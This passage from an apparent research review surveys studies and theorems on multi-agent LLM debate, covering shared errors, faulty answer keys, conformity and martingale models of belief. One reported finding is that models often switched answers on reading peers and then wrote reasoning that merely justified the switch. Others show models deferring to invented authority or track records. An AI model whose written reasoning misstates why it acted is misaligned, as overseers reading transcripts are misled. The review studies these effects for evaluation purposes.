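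The format of a multiple-choice test can itself cause models to agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the order of the options on 48 science questions. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answers fell from 50% correct to 29%, and it chose the fourth option too rarely in any order. If two models avoid the same position, some of their shared errors have nothing to do with the subject. To allow for this when comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, Ding estimated how many matches to expect from how often each model chose each letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed, compared with about five expected matches. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. For Claude Opus 4.7 the excess was not statistically significant, and all three samples were small.

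Models can also appear to share an error when the answer key or the grading is wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models gave the same supposedly wrong answer. On six of those seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Similarly, two of Liu's six joint errors on GPQA were correct answers that the grading program failed to recognize because of their wording. Liu reports grading GPQA by comparing option letters, yet the answers described are numbers and sentences, so the GPQA scores should be treated with some caution.

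Faulty keys especially distort comparisons between stronger and weaker models. Suppose that each question has nine wrong options and that 3 questions in 100 have a wrong key. Two models know the true answers to those three, and their errors on the other 97 are unrelated. If both models score 60%, they will give the same answer on about 27% of the questions they both appear to miss. If both score 90%, they will do so on about 87%, because the faulty questions make up most of their apparent joint errors. The models share no misconception in either case. Faulty keys could therefore explain part of the rise in similarity with accuracy that Kim, Goel and their colleagues found. They could also raise the correlation among the leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested. Under the same assumptions, judges who score 92% would have an error correlation of about 0.36.

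Faulty answer keys can't explain all the errors that models share. In Bradley's data, the typical pair of models had more than 4,500 wrong answers in common, far more than the test's known flaws could account for, and such pairs still matched much more often than chance. Bradley considers the faulty questions exceptions.

### Which questions the objection fits

Ding's study tested the same models, with the same methods, on competition mathematics and four-option science questions. It sampled each model 50 times per question and measured how closely agreement among the samples tracked whether the majority answer was right. In all six model and prompt conditions, the correlation was stronger for mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. The rank correlations were 0.31 to 0.59 for mathematics and 0.20 to 0.38 for science. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave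 the same answer to a science question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Liu's results for unanimous juries show a similar difference. On MATH-500, the four models were unanimous on 85% of problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. Only 70% of unanimous answers were right on MMLU-Pro, and 77% on GPQA, which would rise to about 85% if the two wrongly graded answers counted as correct. Unanimity would therefore filter pseudo-labels well on MATH-500 but poorly on the other two benchmarks.

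The objection is therefore strongest for questions that models answer mainly from what they have read, especially when one wrong answer is much more familiar than the rest. The tongue map and many scientific conventions are examples. The objection is stronger still when models have only two or three possible answers to choose from. Adding models from other companies helps a little on such questions, but agreement among the models remains weak evidence.

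Models are much less likely to give the same wrong answer to problems that take several steps and allow many different mistakes. Their wrong answers often differ, so the correct answer can win a vote even when most models are wrong. Even in mathematics, though, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models failed on the same problem from their benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

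## What happens when models read each other's answers

When models read each other's answers, a model with a good argument may persuade a majority that shares a mistake, or it may switch to the majority's answer.

### The 2023 protocol and its results

Later experiments on consensus-seeking debate mostly vary a protocol that Du and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. Several copies of a model answer the question separately and write out their reasoning.
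2. A program inserts the other copies' full answers into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. All the copies revise at the same time, and the exchange can repeat with the revised answers.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the answer that most copies give becomes the group's answer.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of ChatGPT correctly counted 595 gems. The other made mistakes in its algebra and answered 225. After reading the correct solution, it fixed the number of rubies but not the number of emeralds, and answered 560. After another exchange, it answered 595.

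The copies kept their own answers longer when the prompt called the other answers "additional advice" than when they were told to update "based off the opinion of other agents", and the group's final answers were more accurate with the first wording. Du and colleagues found the models rather agreeable overall and suggested that training on human preferences might be one cause.

Their main experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of their tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

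| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy answers once | 67.0 | 77.0 | 63.9 |
| One copy reconsiders its answer | 72.1 | 75.0 | 57.7 |
| Majority vote | 69.0 | 81.0 | not tested |
| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 | 71.1 |

These figures are mainly of historical interest, since the model got a third of the arithmetic problems wrong when it worked alone. Each test had 100 problems, so debate's lead of four problems over voting in school mathematics is well within the margin of error. Its lead of almost 13 points in arithmetic is probably real.

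The cause of that lead is less clear. Three copies answering over two rounds write at least six answers, while the vote apparently pooled only three, so debate used more computation. Du and colleagues also never had three copies reconsider separately and then vote, so the group may have improved because its members read each other's work or because each of them tried again. They left out the vote on MMLU because, they said, answers in their factual tests were hard to compare. That is true of the biographies they also tested, but not of MMLU's multiple-choice answers.

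### Adding a reflection control

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with reflection alone. The study gave 2,400 questions on knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety (such as whether to refuse a harmful request) to three open-weight models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B). Three copies of the same model answered separately and then debated for three rounds. In the reflection control, the copies received the same prompts for the same number of rounds but did not see each other's answers.

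For Qwen and Gemma, the majority answer after debate was correct 1.2 percentage points more often than the majority of the opening answers. For Llama the gain was 0.5 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Gains this small are consistent with an earlier theoretical result, which Batra and colleagues cite, that debate by itself leaves expected correctness unchanged. Debate clearly outperformed the reflection control only for Llama, because Llama's copies became less accurate when they reconsidered alone and mostly avoided that loss when they read the other answers.

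The mix of questions may have reduced the measured gain from debate. These comparisons leave out every question with a numerical answer, which excludes most of the mathematics. In mathematics, models' wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right one can stand out. Of the 1,700 questions with a reference answer, 900 concern moral judgment or safety, where "correct" means matching the response the benchmark's designers intended. A purely mathematical test might have shown a larger gain.

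### How a split becomes a consensus

Debate made unanimous wrong answers more common in all three models. Compared with the reflection control, the rate rose by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

Debate can make a group slightly more accurate overall and also unanimously wrong more often. If two of three copies repeat the myth about the tongue, the majority is wrong before the debate. If the third copy then switches to their answer, the group's accuracy stays the same, but the disagreement that might have prompted someone to check is gone. A developer who accepted only unanimous answers as pseudo-labels would reject this answer before the debate and accept it afterward.

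When copies of a model disagree at first and then reach consensus, they usually adopt the majority's answer. Among groups that started split two to one and ended unanimous, 73% to 83% chose the majority's original answer. The rest chose the minority's answer or a new one. The initial majority was also the most common source of wrong unanimous answers.

Batra and colleagues continued the debates for twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. By the end, 94% to 99% of the groups that had disagreed at the start were unanimous, compared with about 36% under reflection, where each copy reconsidered alone. On the initially disputed questions that had a reference answer, three copies were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after debate and 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. By the formula for effective voters, the correlation between two copies' correctness was about 0.90 to 0.97 after debate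 and 0.21 to 0.38 after reflection.

When nearly all the copies give the same answer, they are right or wrong together, so the effective number is almost inevitably close to one. This would do no harm if the copies had combined their information before agreeing, since an ideal group would also end up unanimous. But the group's final answer should then clearly beat a vote on the opening answers, and in the three-round debates the gain was about one point.

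### Why a model changes its answer

In a debate transcript, a model appears to read the other solutions, work through the problem again, and then change its answer. Batra and colleagues tested whether that is the actual order. They stopped each copy of the model after it had read the others' messages but before it had written any reasoning of its own, and forced it to pick an option.

When a copy of Qwen changed its answer in debate, its forced choice already matched the new answer in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when it changed its answer under reflection. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama, and 49% and 13% for Gemma. In many debate turns, then, the copy appears to have changed its answer on reading the other messages and then written reasoning to justify the change. A person who judged the debate by its transcript could easily mistake that reasoning for the cause of the change.

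Another experiment suggests that the models did more than copy the answers they saw. Batra and colleagues showed copies of a model either the others' final answers alone or their reasoning with the final-answer line removed. They measured how much each message raised the odds that a copy would give a peer's answer rather than repeat its own previous one. For Qwen, the bare answer multiplied those odds by about 1.8, and the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. When the two effects are added on the logarithmic scale the researchers used, reasoning accounts for 69% of the total for Qwen and 60% for Gemma.

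The two findings are compatible because the peers' reasoning is already in the prompt when the copy makes its forced choice. A model can respond to an argument as it processes the text, without first writing out an assessment. But the advantage of reasoning over bare answers is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, since a written solution usually reveals its answer even without the last line.

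A model that responds to reasoning may not be responding to how good the reasoning is. When Batra and colleagues relabeled a peer's message as the model's own earlier answer, without changing its wording, the odds that the model chose the answer in it rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. They also gave models made-up descriptions of the peer. Calling its track record strong instead of poor raised the odds of its answer by a factor of 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Calling the peer a professor made almost no difference for Qwen and Llama, but about doubled the odds for Gemma.

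*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that false explanations made three models more likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer. The researchers picked 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to give way and showed it a wrong answer from one peer. GPT-4o adopted that answer in 64% of cases when it saw the answer alone and in 87% when a plausible but wrong explanation came with it. The same explanations raised adoption from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. Compared with the answer alone, general text that didn't help solve the problem also raised adoption for GPT-4o (to 78%) and Qwen3-Plus (to 36%), but lowered it for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (to 12%). Because of how the researchers chose the cases, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary debates.

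### Three ways to lose a right answer

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) looked for the points where debate loses correct answers. They tested three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, which Batra and colleagues also tested. In each group, ten copies of a model answered a question and then revised their answers twice, each time after reading the other nine copies' answers and shortened reasoning. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which contains difficult multiple-choice questions from subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

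Besides the reflection control, the study had a control in which copies read reasoning about unrelated problems. The table gives the percentage of group answers that were correct under each condition. Its last two columns give the number of tokens per problem. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Test and model | Debate | Reflection | Unrelated reasoning | Tokens, debate | Tokens, reflection |
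|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |

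Debate scored below reflection in every row, but some of the differences are weak evidence. Neither result for Llama was statistically significant, and every row except Qwen on GSM-Hard is based on only 100 questions. The margins of error also appear to be calculated as if three runs on the same questions were three separate sets of questions.

The first row is the most reliable because it covers 1,017 problems. In that test, copies did better after reading reasoning about unrelated problems than after reading each other's solutions to the problem they were solving. The debating group's accuracy still rose from round to round, so without the controls, the exchange would have seemed to cause the improvement.

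Bertalanič and Fortuna identify three ways in which debate fails, one of which is conformity. They report that copies adopted the previous round's most popular answer at rates of up to 85.5%, with the highest rate for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. That rate probably includes many copies that already held the popular answer. It can't be the share of copies that switched, because 87% of right answers in those debates stayed right. The level of agreement is better evidence of conformity. On average, 90% of Qwen's copies gave the same answer after debate on MMLU-Hard, compared with 82% after reflection. For Llama on GSM-Hard, the figures were 68% and 47%. The debating groups were no more accurate in either case.

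Debate can also lead models to abandon correct answers. Copies of Ministral abandoned 70% of their right answers on GSM-Hard after reading each other's messages. That figure may be unreliable because Bertalanič and Fortuna limited answers on that test to 350 tokens. When they tried the same limit on MMLU-Hard, 82% of Ministral's answers broke off or were otherwise unreadable. In the other five rows, copies abandoned between 7% and 21% of their right answers.

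The same exchanges corrected between 8% and 19% of wrong answers, but this range can't be compared directly with the losses, which are a share of right answers. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen lost 12.9% of its right answers and corrected 18.9% of its wrong ones, which Bertalanič and Fortuna count as a net improvement. If about 60% of the answers were right beforehand, though, the losses and corrections each come to roughly 7.6% of all answers and cancel out.

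Finally, the vote can discard a right answer that some copies still have after debate. On MMLU-Hard, at least one copy of Llama had the right answer to 69% of the questions after debate, but the group's answer was right on 45%. Some of the individual copies' right answers will be lucky guesses, since there were ten copies and four options. Debate explains only part of the gap, because voting can also discard right answers when the copies don't see each other's. When Ministral's copies revised separately on GSM-Hard, the gap was still about 19 points.

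Debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as reflection, based on the table's totals, mostly because each copy had to read nine messages in every revision. Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave a single copy ten times the usual output limit and told it to check its own work. This single copy matched or beat the full debate while using far fewer tokens.

### Separating correction from copying

A model may change its answer because it tried the problem again, because it read a good argument, or because it deferred to other copies. Hao and colleagues separated these influences using five copies of GPT-4o, which first answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. On the 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy reconsidered its first answer in three separate runs, once alone, once after seeing the other copies' answers, and once after seeing those answers with reasoning. That gave 5,200 cases,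 one for each copy on each question.

In 37% of the cases, the copy changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. An experiment without this control could have attributed all of those changes to the other copies' influence. On the same benchmark, the rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

In the other 3,277 cases, the copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 29% of these, it switched to another copy's answer after seeing the other copies' answers without their reasoning. Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In another 487 cases, the copy switched only when it saw the reasoning, and these switches introduced slightly more errors (166) than they corrected (146).

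On the disputed questions, individual copies were right 42.2% of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading the others' reasoning. The group vote, which Hao and colleagues calculated over all 4,900 questions, did not share in that improvement:

| Condition | Accuracy of the majority vote | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Opening answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
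| Seeing the others' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the others' reasoning corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. It also used 57% more tokens. The result resembles that of the Zurich students, whose individual estimates improved through exchange while the group's estimate barely did.

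Shared errors explain part of this. In 49% of the cases where a copy kept a wrong answer after reconsidering, none of the other four copies had the right answer either. In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o four peer answers and controlled how many of them were right. It ended up with the right answer in 6% of cases when no peer had it, 14% when one did, 61% when two did, and 89% when three did. The small rise from 6% to 14% gives little support to the hope that one well-informed model can correct a group.

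Some of the evidence favors debate. After adjusting for how many copies backed each answer, wrong copies of GPT-4o with at least one correct peer switched to the right answer 33% of the time, while correct copies switched to a wrong answer 24% of the time. GPT-4o therefore had some ability to recognize a right answer. When the answers included reasoning, the rates rose to 40% and 32%, so the reasoning made GPT-4o easier to persuade in both directions without making it more selective. A prompt urging likely switchers to think independently reduced both corrections and new errors.

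### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used small models, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran a preliminary test on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, and measured a conformity rate of 95.4%, the highest in their study. Like the earlier rates, this one probably counts copies that already agreed. Hao and colleagues found corrections at least as common as new errors in all eight model-benchmark combinations they tried, including those with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus. However, outside the main GPT-4o experiment, the margins of error were too wide to establish a difference.

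In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) tested much newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol. Two or three models debated each of 50 survey questions about political and social issues. Some groups consisted of copies of Terra, some of all three OpenAI models, and some of Terra with two open-weight models from other developers. A model's answer on its last turn matched its opening answer in 92% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the group.

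The models' stated agreement was much easier to change than their answers. Models told to seek common ground reported strong agreement with the message they were answering in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% for models told to challenge each other. Yet models in the two-model debates switched answers in only about 5% of turns. Qian also secretly told some models to argue against their partner's main conclusion. The partners expressed far more disagreement in response, but they changed their answers in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the corresponding ordinary debates.

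The newer models seem much less easily swayed than GPT-4o, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Hao and colleagues studied only questions on which the copies disagreed, whereas Qian's models often agreed from the start and so had nothing to change. Qian's experiment also used survey questions, which have no correct answer, so it can't show whether frontier models correct each other's mistakes or pass them on. Testing this would be difficult even with factual questions, because the strongest models make fewer mistakes and tend to make the same ones, which leaves few disagreements for a debate to resolve.

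Qian's models usually said so when they changed their answers. When OpenAI models debated each other, they switched every time they reported strong agreement with a peer's objection, although there were only about 35 such cases. In one debate, a model switched after its peer pointed out that people ordinarily read the survey question in a way it had not considered. Qian suspects that such exchanges are rare because every model answers from the same prompt and knowledge.

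## Does exchange move beliefs toward truth? The mathematics

Experiments show what happened to particular models on particular questions, while a theorem can identify the conditions under which exchange helps or harms any group. Since 2024, researchers have published several theorems about consensus-seeking debate that seem at first to conflict. One implies that debate leaves a model's expected accuracy unchanged, another that debate does worse the more models share a misconception, and a third that debate beats a majority vote.

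### Agreement comes easily

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot published a model of how a group reaches consensus. Each member has a numerical estimate and gives every member, itself included, a fixed weight, with the weights adding up to one. In each round, every member replaces its estimate with the average of everyone's estimates, using its own weights. If each member keeps some weight on its own estimate and can influence every other member, directly or through others, all the estimates approach the same number.

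Suppose three models estimate a tower's height at 80, 100 and 150 meters. The first is stubborn and puts a weight of 0.8 on its own estimate and 0.1 on each of the others. The other two each put 0.4 on the first model, 0.4 on themselves and 0.2 on the remaining model. The stubborn model then has two thirds of the final influence and the others one sixth each, so the group settles on 95 meters. If the stubborn model had said 150 and the others 80 and 100, the group would have settled on 130, because the result is calculated from the estimates and weights alone, without the tower's real height.

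DeGroot's consensus is an average of the opening estimates, so it keeps any bias that all the members share. When all members have equal influence, it equals the average from simple pooling.

In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a different kind of result, about two people who reason perfectly by the rules of probability. They begin with a common prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities before either has any private information. Each then learns something the other doesn't know. If their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows, and so on), those probabilities must be equal.

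They can, however, agree without having used what they know. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, shows each person a different one, and asks how likely the coins are to match. Both people answer 50%, so they agree at once, and repeating their answers would teach them nothing, although together they have seen both coins. If one of them says "mine is heads", the other knows immediately whether the coins match. Exchanging reasons can therefore settle a question that exchanging conclusions leaves open, which is the best theoretical argument for debating instead of voting.

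Aumann's condition requires the two people to start with the same prior, which may be inaccurate. Copies of one language model come close to having a common prior, although they are far from perfect reasoners. If that prior includes the myth about the tongue, the copies will agree on the myth. They also have little private information to share, because they learned from the same text and differ mainly in which words they sampled.

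### Beliefs as counts

The theorem that debate by itself leaves expected correctness unchanged comes from Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*. They represent a model's belief by a count for each possible answer. The model gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. After reading a round of answers, it adds one to an answer's count for every copy that gave it. (The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities, and adding observations to them is the usual Bayesian update.)

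Three copies of a model answer a question with two possible answers. Each copy starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. Each then reads all three answers, including its own, and adds them to its counts. On average, 1.8 of the three answers are right, so the expected count for the right answer is 4.8 out of 8. The expected probability of a correct answer is still 0.6.

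An individual debate can still go well or badly:

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 0.625 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 0.5 |
| 0 | 6.4% | 0.375 |

Belief in the right answer rises about 65% of the time, but the falls are larger than the rises, so the average change is zero. The average change is also zero in every later round, whatever happened before. Belief is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example. Some gamblers go home richer, but playing longer doesn't raise anyone's expected winnings.

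The martingale describes one copy's belief, but the group answers by vote. In the example, a vote on the three opening answers is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote after one round of debate is right 64.2% of the time. Accuracy falls because all three copies have read the same answers, so an unlucky set of answers tends to push them all toward the same error, and the vote has fewer independent errors to cancel. If each copy had started with a belief of 0.4, debate would have raised the vote's accuracy slightly, from 35.2% to 35.8%. Voting amplifies whichever answer the copies already favor, and debate weakens that effect, which lowers accuracy when they favor the right answer.

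Choi and colleagues prove the result for identical copies that all read one another, and for separate groups of such copies. It can fail for an individual copy when each one reads only some of the others. Individual beliefs can also change in expectation when the models differ. If the models all read one another and start with equal total counts, only their average belief must stay constant in expectation. Suppose one model has a belief of 0.9 in the right answer and two others have 0.5, all three with a total count of 10. After one round, the expected belief falls to 0.84 for the first model and rises to 0.53 for each of the other two. The first model's loss equals the others' combined gain, so the average stays at 0.63.

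All of this depends on the assumption that a peer's answer counts as one vote, whatever argument comes with it. A flawless proof of the right answer adds one vote, the same as a blunder that leads to a wrong answer. Under that rule, identical copies gain no new information from each other's answers, because each copy draws its answer from the same probabilities that the others already have.

Real models do respond to reasoning. Batra and colleagues found that seeing reasoning swayed copies of Qwen and Gemma more than seeing bare answers did. That alone doesn't overturn the theorem's conclusion. If sound and unsound reasoning are equally persuasive, the models will change their answers more often, but the gains and losses in accuracy will still cancel.

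### How well the experiments fit

Choi and colleagues tested their theory with five copies of the same model on seven benchmarks, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common sense, and judgments about which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. They tried three communication patterns: every copy read all the others, each copy read only some of the others, or a central copy collected the answers. Debates lasted two, three or five rounds. The table shows average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, with the best of the nine debate settings for each model.

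| Model | One copy alone | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.05% | 73.77% | 76.91% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.03% | 69.90% | 72.42% |

The vote won on average even though debate had the advantage of using the best of nine settings, picked after the fact. The results differed widely by subject. For Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from the two mathematical tests, including arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the debate 76%. On the other five benchmarks, the same debate setting averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. For Llama, the vote led even on those five, by 66.1% to 64.6%.

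Earlier studies reported that debate beat voting, but part of the difference may come from how a program extracts the models' answers. When Choi and colleagues told each copy to put its answer in a fixed format, Qwen's vote was right on 94.0% of school mathematics problems and its debate on 88.7%. When they instead used the extraction method of Du and colleagues, the vote scored 67.0% and the debate 75.3%, apparently because the older method missed many correct answers, especially those given before the debate.

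To check the martingale more directly, the researchers tracked the average accuracy of the individual copies over five rounds. It was mostly flat, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. They also reran the next round of some formal-logic debates five times from the same starting point. The average result differed from the starting accuracy by 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points, close to what the theorem requires.

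The five-round series starts at round 1, but elsewhere in the paper the opening answers are round 0, so the series may leave them out. A single copy of Qwen working alone answered 81.4% of the arithmetic problems correctly, but the average at round 1 was only 54.0%. If the numbering is consistent, the first exchange sharply reduced accuracy, which then stayed flat. Such a steep fall in simple arithmetic could also come from answers that were cut off or no longer followed the required format. In either case, flat accuracy from round 1 onward is weaker support for the theorem than it first appears.

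Two other experiments fit better. Hao and colleagues found that reading other copies' reasoning corrected GPT-4o's majority answer exactly as often as it made a correct one wrong, and Batra and colleagues measured a gain close to zero.

Choi and colleagues then removed the symmetry by making any copy that gave the right answer keep it for the remaining rounds, while wrong answers could still change. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, six percentage points above the vote. Real debates can't use this rule, because applying it requires knowing the right answers, but the result shows how much debate could gain if models never abandoned a right answer.

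### Four witnesses from one schoolbook

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), model debate as inference about hidden ideas. A model that reads a question first works out which underlying idea explains it, and the idea then determines its answer. They call these ideas latent concepts. For the question about the tongue, one concept is the taste map and another is that the whole tongue tastes sweetness. Once a model has read its peers' responses, the probability of a new answer is proportional to the sum, over all concepts θ, of

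*P*(answer | θ) × *P*(question | θ) × *P*(θ) × ∏ *P*(peer's response | θ)

The first three factors describe what the model would do on its own. Estornell and Liu call the last factor the skew caused by other agents. It is a product with one term for each response, so each additional response that fits a concept multiplies that concept's weight.

A model that starts with the correct belief about the tongue can therefore switch to the myth quickly. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability, or odds of 9 to 1, to the whole tongue tasting sweetness. It then reads five responses, four that say "the tip" and its own earlier "all of it". Each response is three times as likely under the concept it supports as under the other one. The four "tip" responses divide the odds by 81, and the model's own response multiplies them by 3. The odds become 1 to 3, so the model now assigns a 75% probability to the myth.

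The error is counting the four responses as independent. If all four models learned the myth from the same schoolbooks, they are closer to one witness than to four. A reader who treated them as one witness would divide the odds by 3, multiply them by 3, and stay at 90%. Correlation should reduce the weight of repeated testimony, just as it reduces the effective number of independent voters, but the formula does not correct for it.

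Estornell and Liu prove two theorems about this echo-chamber effect. In the first, as the number of identical models grows, the probability that another round changes their most likely concept falls to zero. The published proof mainly shows that the copies all settle on one concept in a given round, but the remaining step is easy to supply, because copies that answer from the same concept produce responses that fit it best. The second theorem covers similar answers from any models. As more responses point to the same concept, that concept alone comes to determine the next answer, and both the dissenting responses and the question itself lose their influence.

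Both theorems apply as the number of models or responses grows without limit, so they don't determine how strong the effect is with three or five. Estornell and Liu therefore also tested the effect directly, by showing models eleven responses and varying how many gave a chosen target answer. The more responses gave the target answer, the more likely the models were to repeat it.

Their third theorem covers shared misconceptions. They define a model as having a misconception about a true concept if, for more than half of the questions that arise from that concept, the model treats some false concept as the better explanation. The more models have a misconception involving the same false concept, the lower the expected accuracy after the final round. In their example, the models correctly connected the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads" with West Virginia, but they treated West Virginia and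 Virginia as the same place and all reached the same wrong answer.

This theorem shows that debate doesn't protect a group from errors most of its members already share. Estornell and Liu add that extra models are unlikely to help, because models trained on overlapping text will probably share the same misconception. The theorem only compares groups with each other. It doesn't compare debate with majority voting, which also gets worse as more members share a false belief, and it doesn't show that each round of debate makes the group's answers worse.

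In the paper's own experiments, six copies of GPT-3.5 using ordinary debate scored 88% on arithmetic problems, compared with 53% for a single model, and 84% on yes/no questions about a passage, compared with 80%. The paper gives no result for a vote on the opening answers, so pooling the answers could account for much of the improvement.

### Proofs that debate can help

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, start from the same formula and reach the opposite conclusion. By their main theorem, the final answer of a debate is more likely to be right than a majority vote on the opening answers. They need several conditions:

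- The true concept leads to the right answer more often than any false concept does.
- Every model finds the question more probable under the true concept than under any false one.
- No model rules out any concept from the start.
- Once the concept is fixed, the models' responses are independent.
- At least one opening response fits the true concept better than any other.

The second condition explains the conflict with Estornell and Liu. Their theorem describes groups with shared misconceptions, which they define as false concepts that make most questions of a certain kind seem more probable than the true concept does. Hu and colleagues assume that this never happens, so their theorem excludes such groups. On the question about the tongue, every model would have to assign the wording a higher probability under the correct account than under the taste map. A model might still favor the myth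 at first, but the question itself would always count as evidence against it.

The independence condition is also doubtful after the first round, when all the models have read the same messages. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that independence may fail if models copy one another or share strong biases. The requirement of one good opening response seems very weak for such a strong conclusion. In the example above, one true answer among five did not stop a well-informed model from adopting the myth.

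Their supporting theorem is more modest. It shows that models are more likely to answer correctly in the next round if at least one of the responses they read clearly fits the true concept than if none does. That is a good reason to want a correct solution in the discussion, but it doesn't mean that accuracy rises from one round to the next.

In the experiments, seven copies of a model debated for up to ten rounds on tasks such as comparing two responses or spotting false claims. Debate scored higher than the vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, lower in six, and the same in one. The largest gain was about four points and the largest loss almost eight, and many of the differences were smaller than the reported margins of error. Since the theorem guarantees an improvement whenever its conditions hold, the six losses must come from failed conditions or from chance. Gemini 2.0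 Flash, which had the highest single-model score on five of the six benchmarks, did better with debate on all six. A stronger model may be better at recognizing a good argument, but the study didn't test this.

On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons between responses, the number of correct copies varied widely between groups before the debate. By round 2, most groups had either seven correct copies or none. The copies had converged, as expected from DeGroot's model, but in some groups they converged on the wrong answer.

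Two studies from 2026 keep the counts of Choi and colleagues but don't weigh all answers equally. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let each copy attach a confidence score to its answer, and the other copies add a larger count for a more confident answer. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, the expected belief in the right answer drifts upward. This makes the belief a submartingale, like a gambler's money in a game that favors the gambler.

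Suppose the three copies in the earlier example again start with counts of 3 and 2, but a right answer now adds two to its count and a wrong answer adds one. The expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to about 0.66 in one round. If wrong answers get the double weight instead, the expected belief in the right answer falls to about 0.53. Confidence therefore helps only if it tracks correctness, and the exchange does harm when models are most confident about their mistakes.

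Models rarely meet that condition without help. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness. Zhu and colleagues warn that models tend to be overconfident, and they trained theirs to state suitable confidence and to use the confidence of others, rewarding them according to whether each answer was right. Debates between the trained models scored higher than a vote in 11 of 12 comparisons. But the information that broke the symmetry came from known answers, which the proposed loop doesn't have.

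Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a different ingredient. After reading its peers, each copy also makes a private critique of what it has read, and the critique adds counts of its own. They define the critique's advantage, δ, as the expected count it adds to the right answer minus the count it would add if it merely repeated the copy's current belief. The expected belief in the right answer then changes by

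δ / (*S* + *C*)

where *S* is the copy's total count before the round and *C* is the total that the round adds. As with the original theorem, this formula requires that a copy's belief equal the average belief of those it reads.

Suppose the critique adds two counts in the example. If it repeats the current belief, 1.2 of them go to the right answer, so δ is 0 and the belief stays at 0.6. If a better critique gives 1.6 to the right answer, δ is 0.4. With *S* equal to 5 and *C* equal to 5 (two counts from the critique and three from the answers), the belief rises to 0.64. If the critique gives only 0.8 to the right answer, the belief falls to 0.56.

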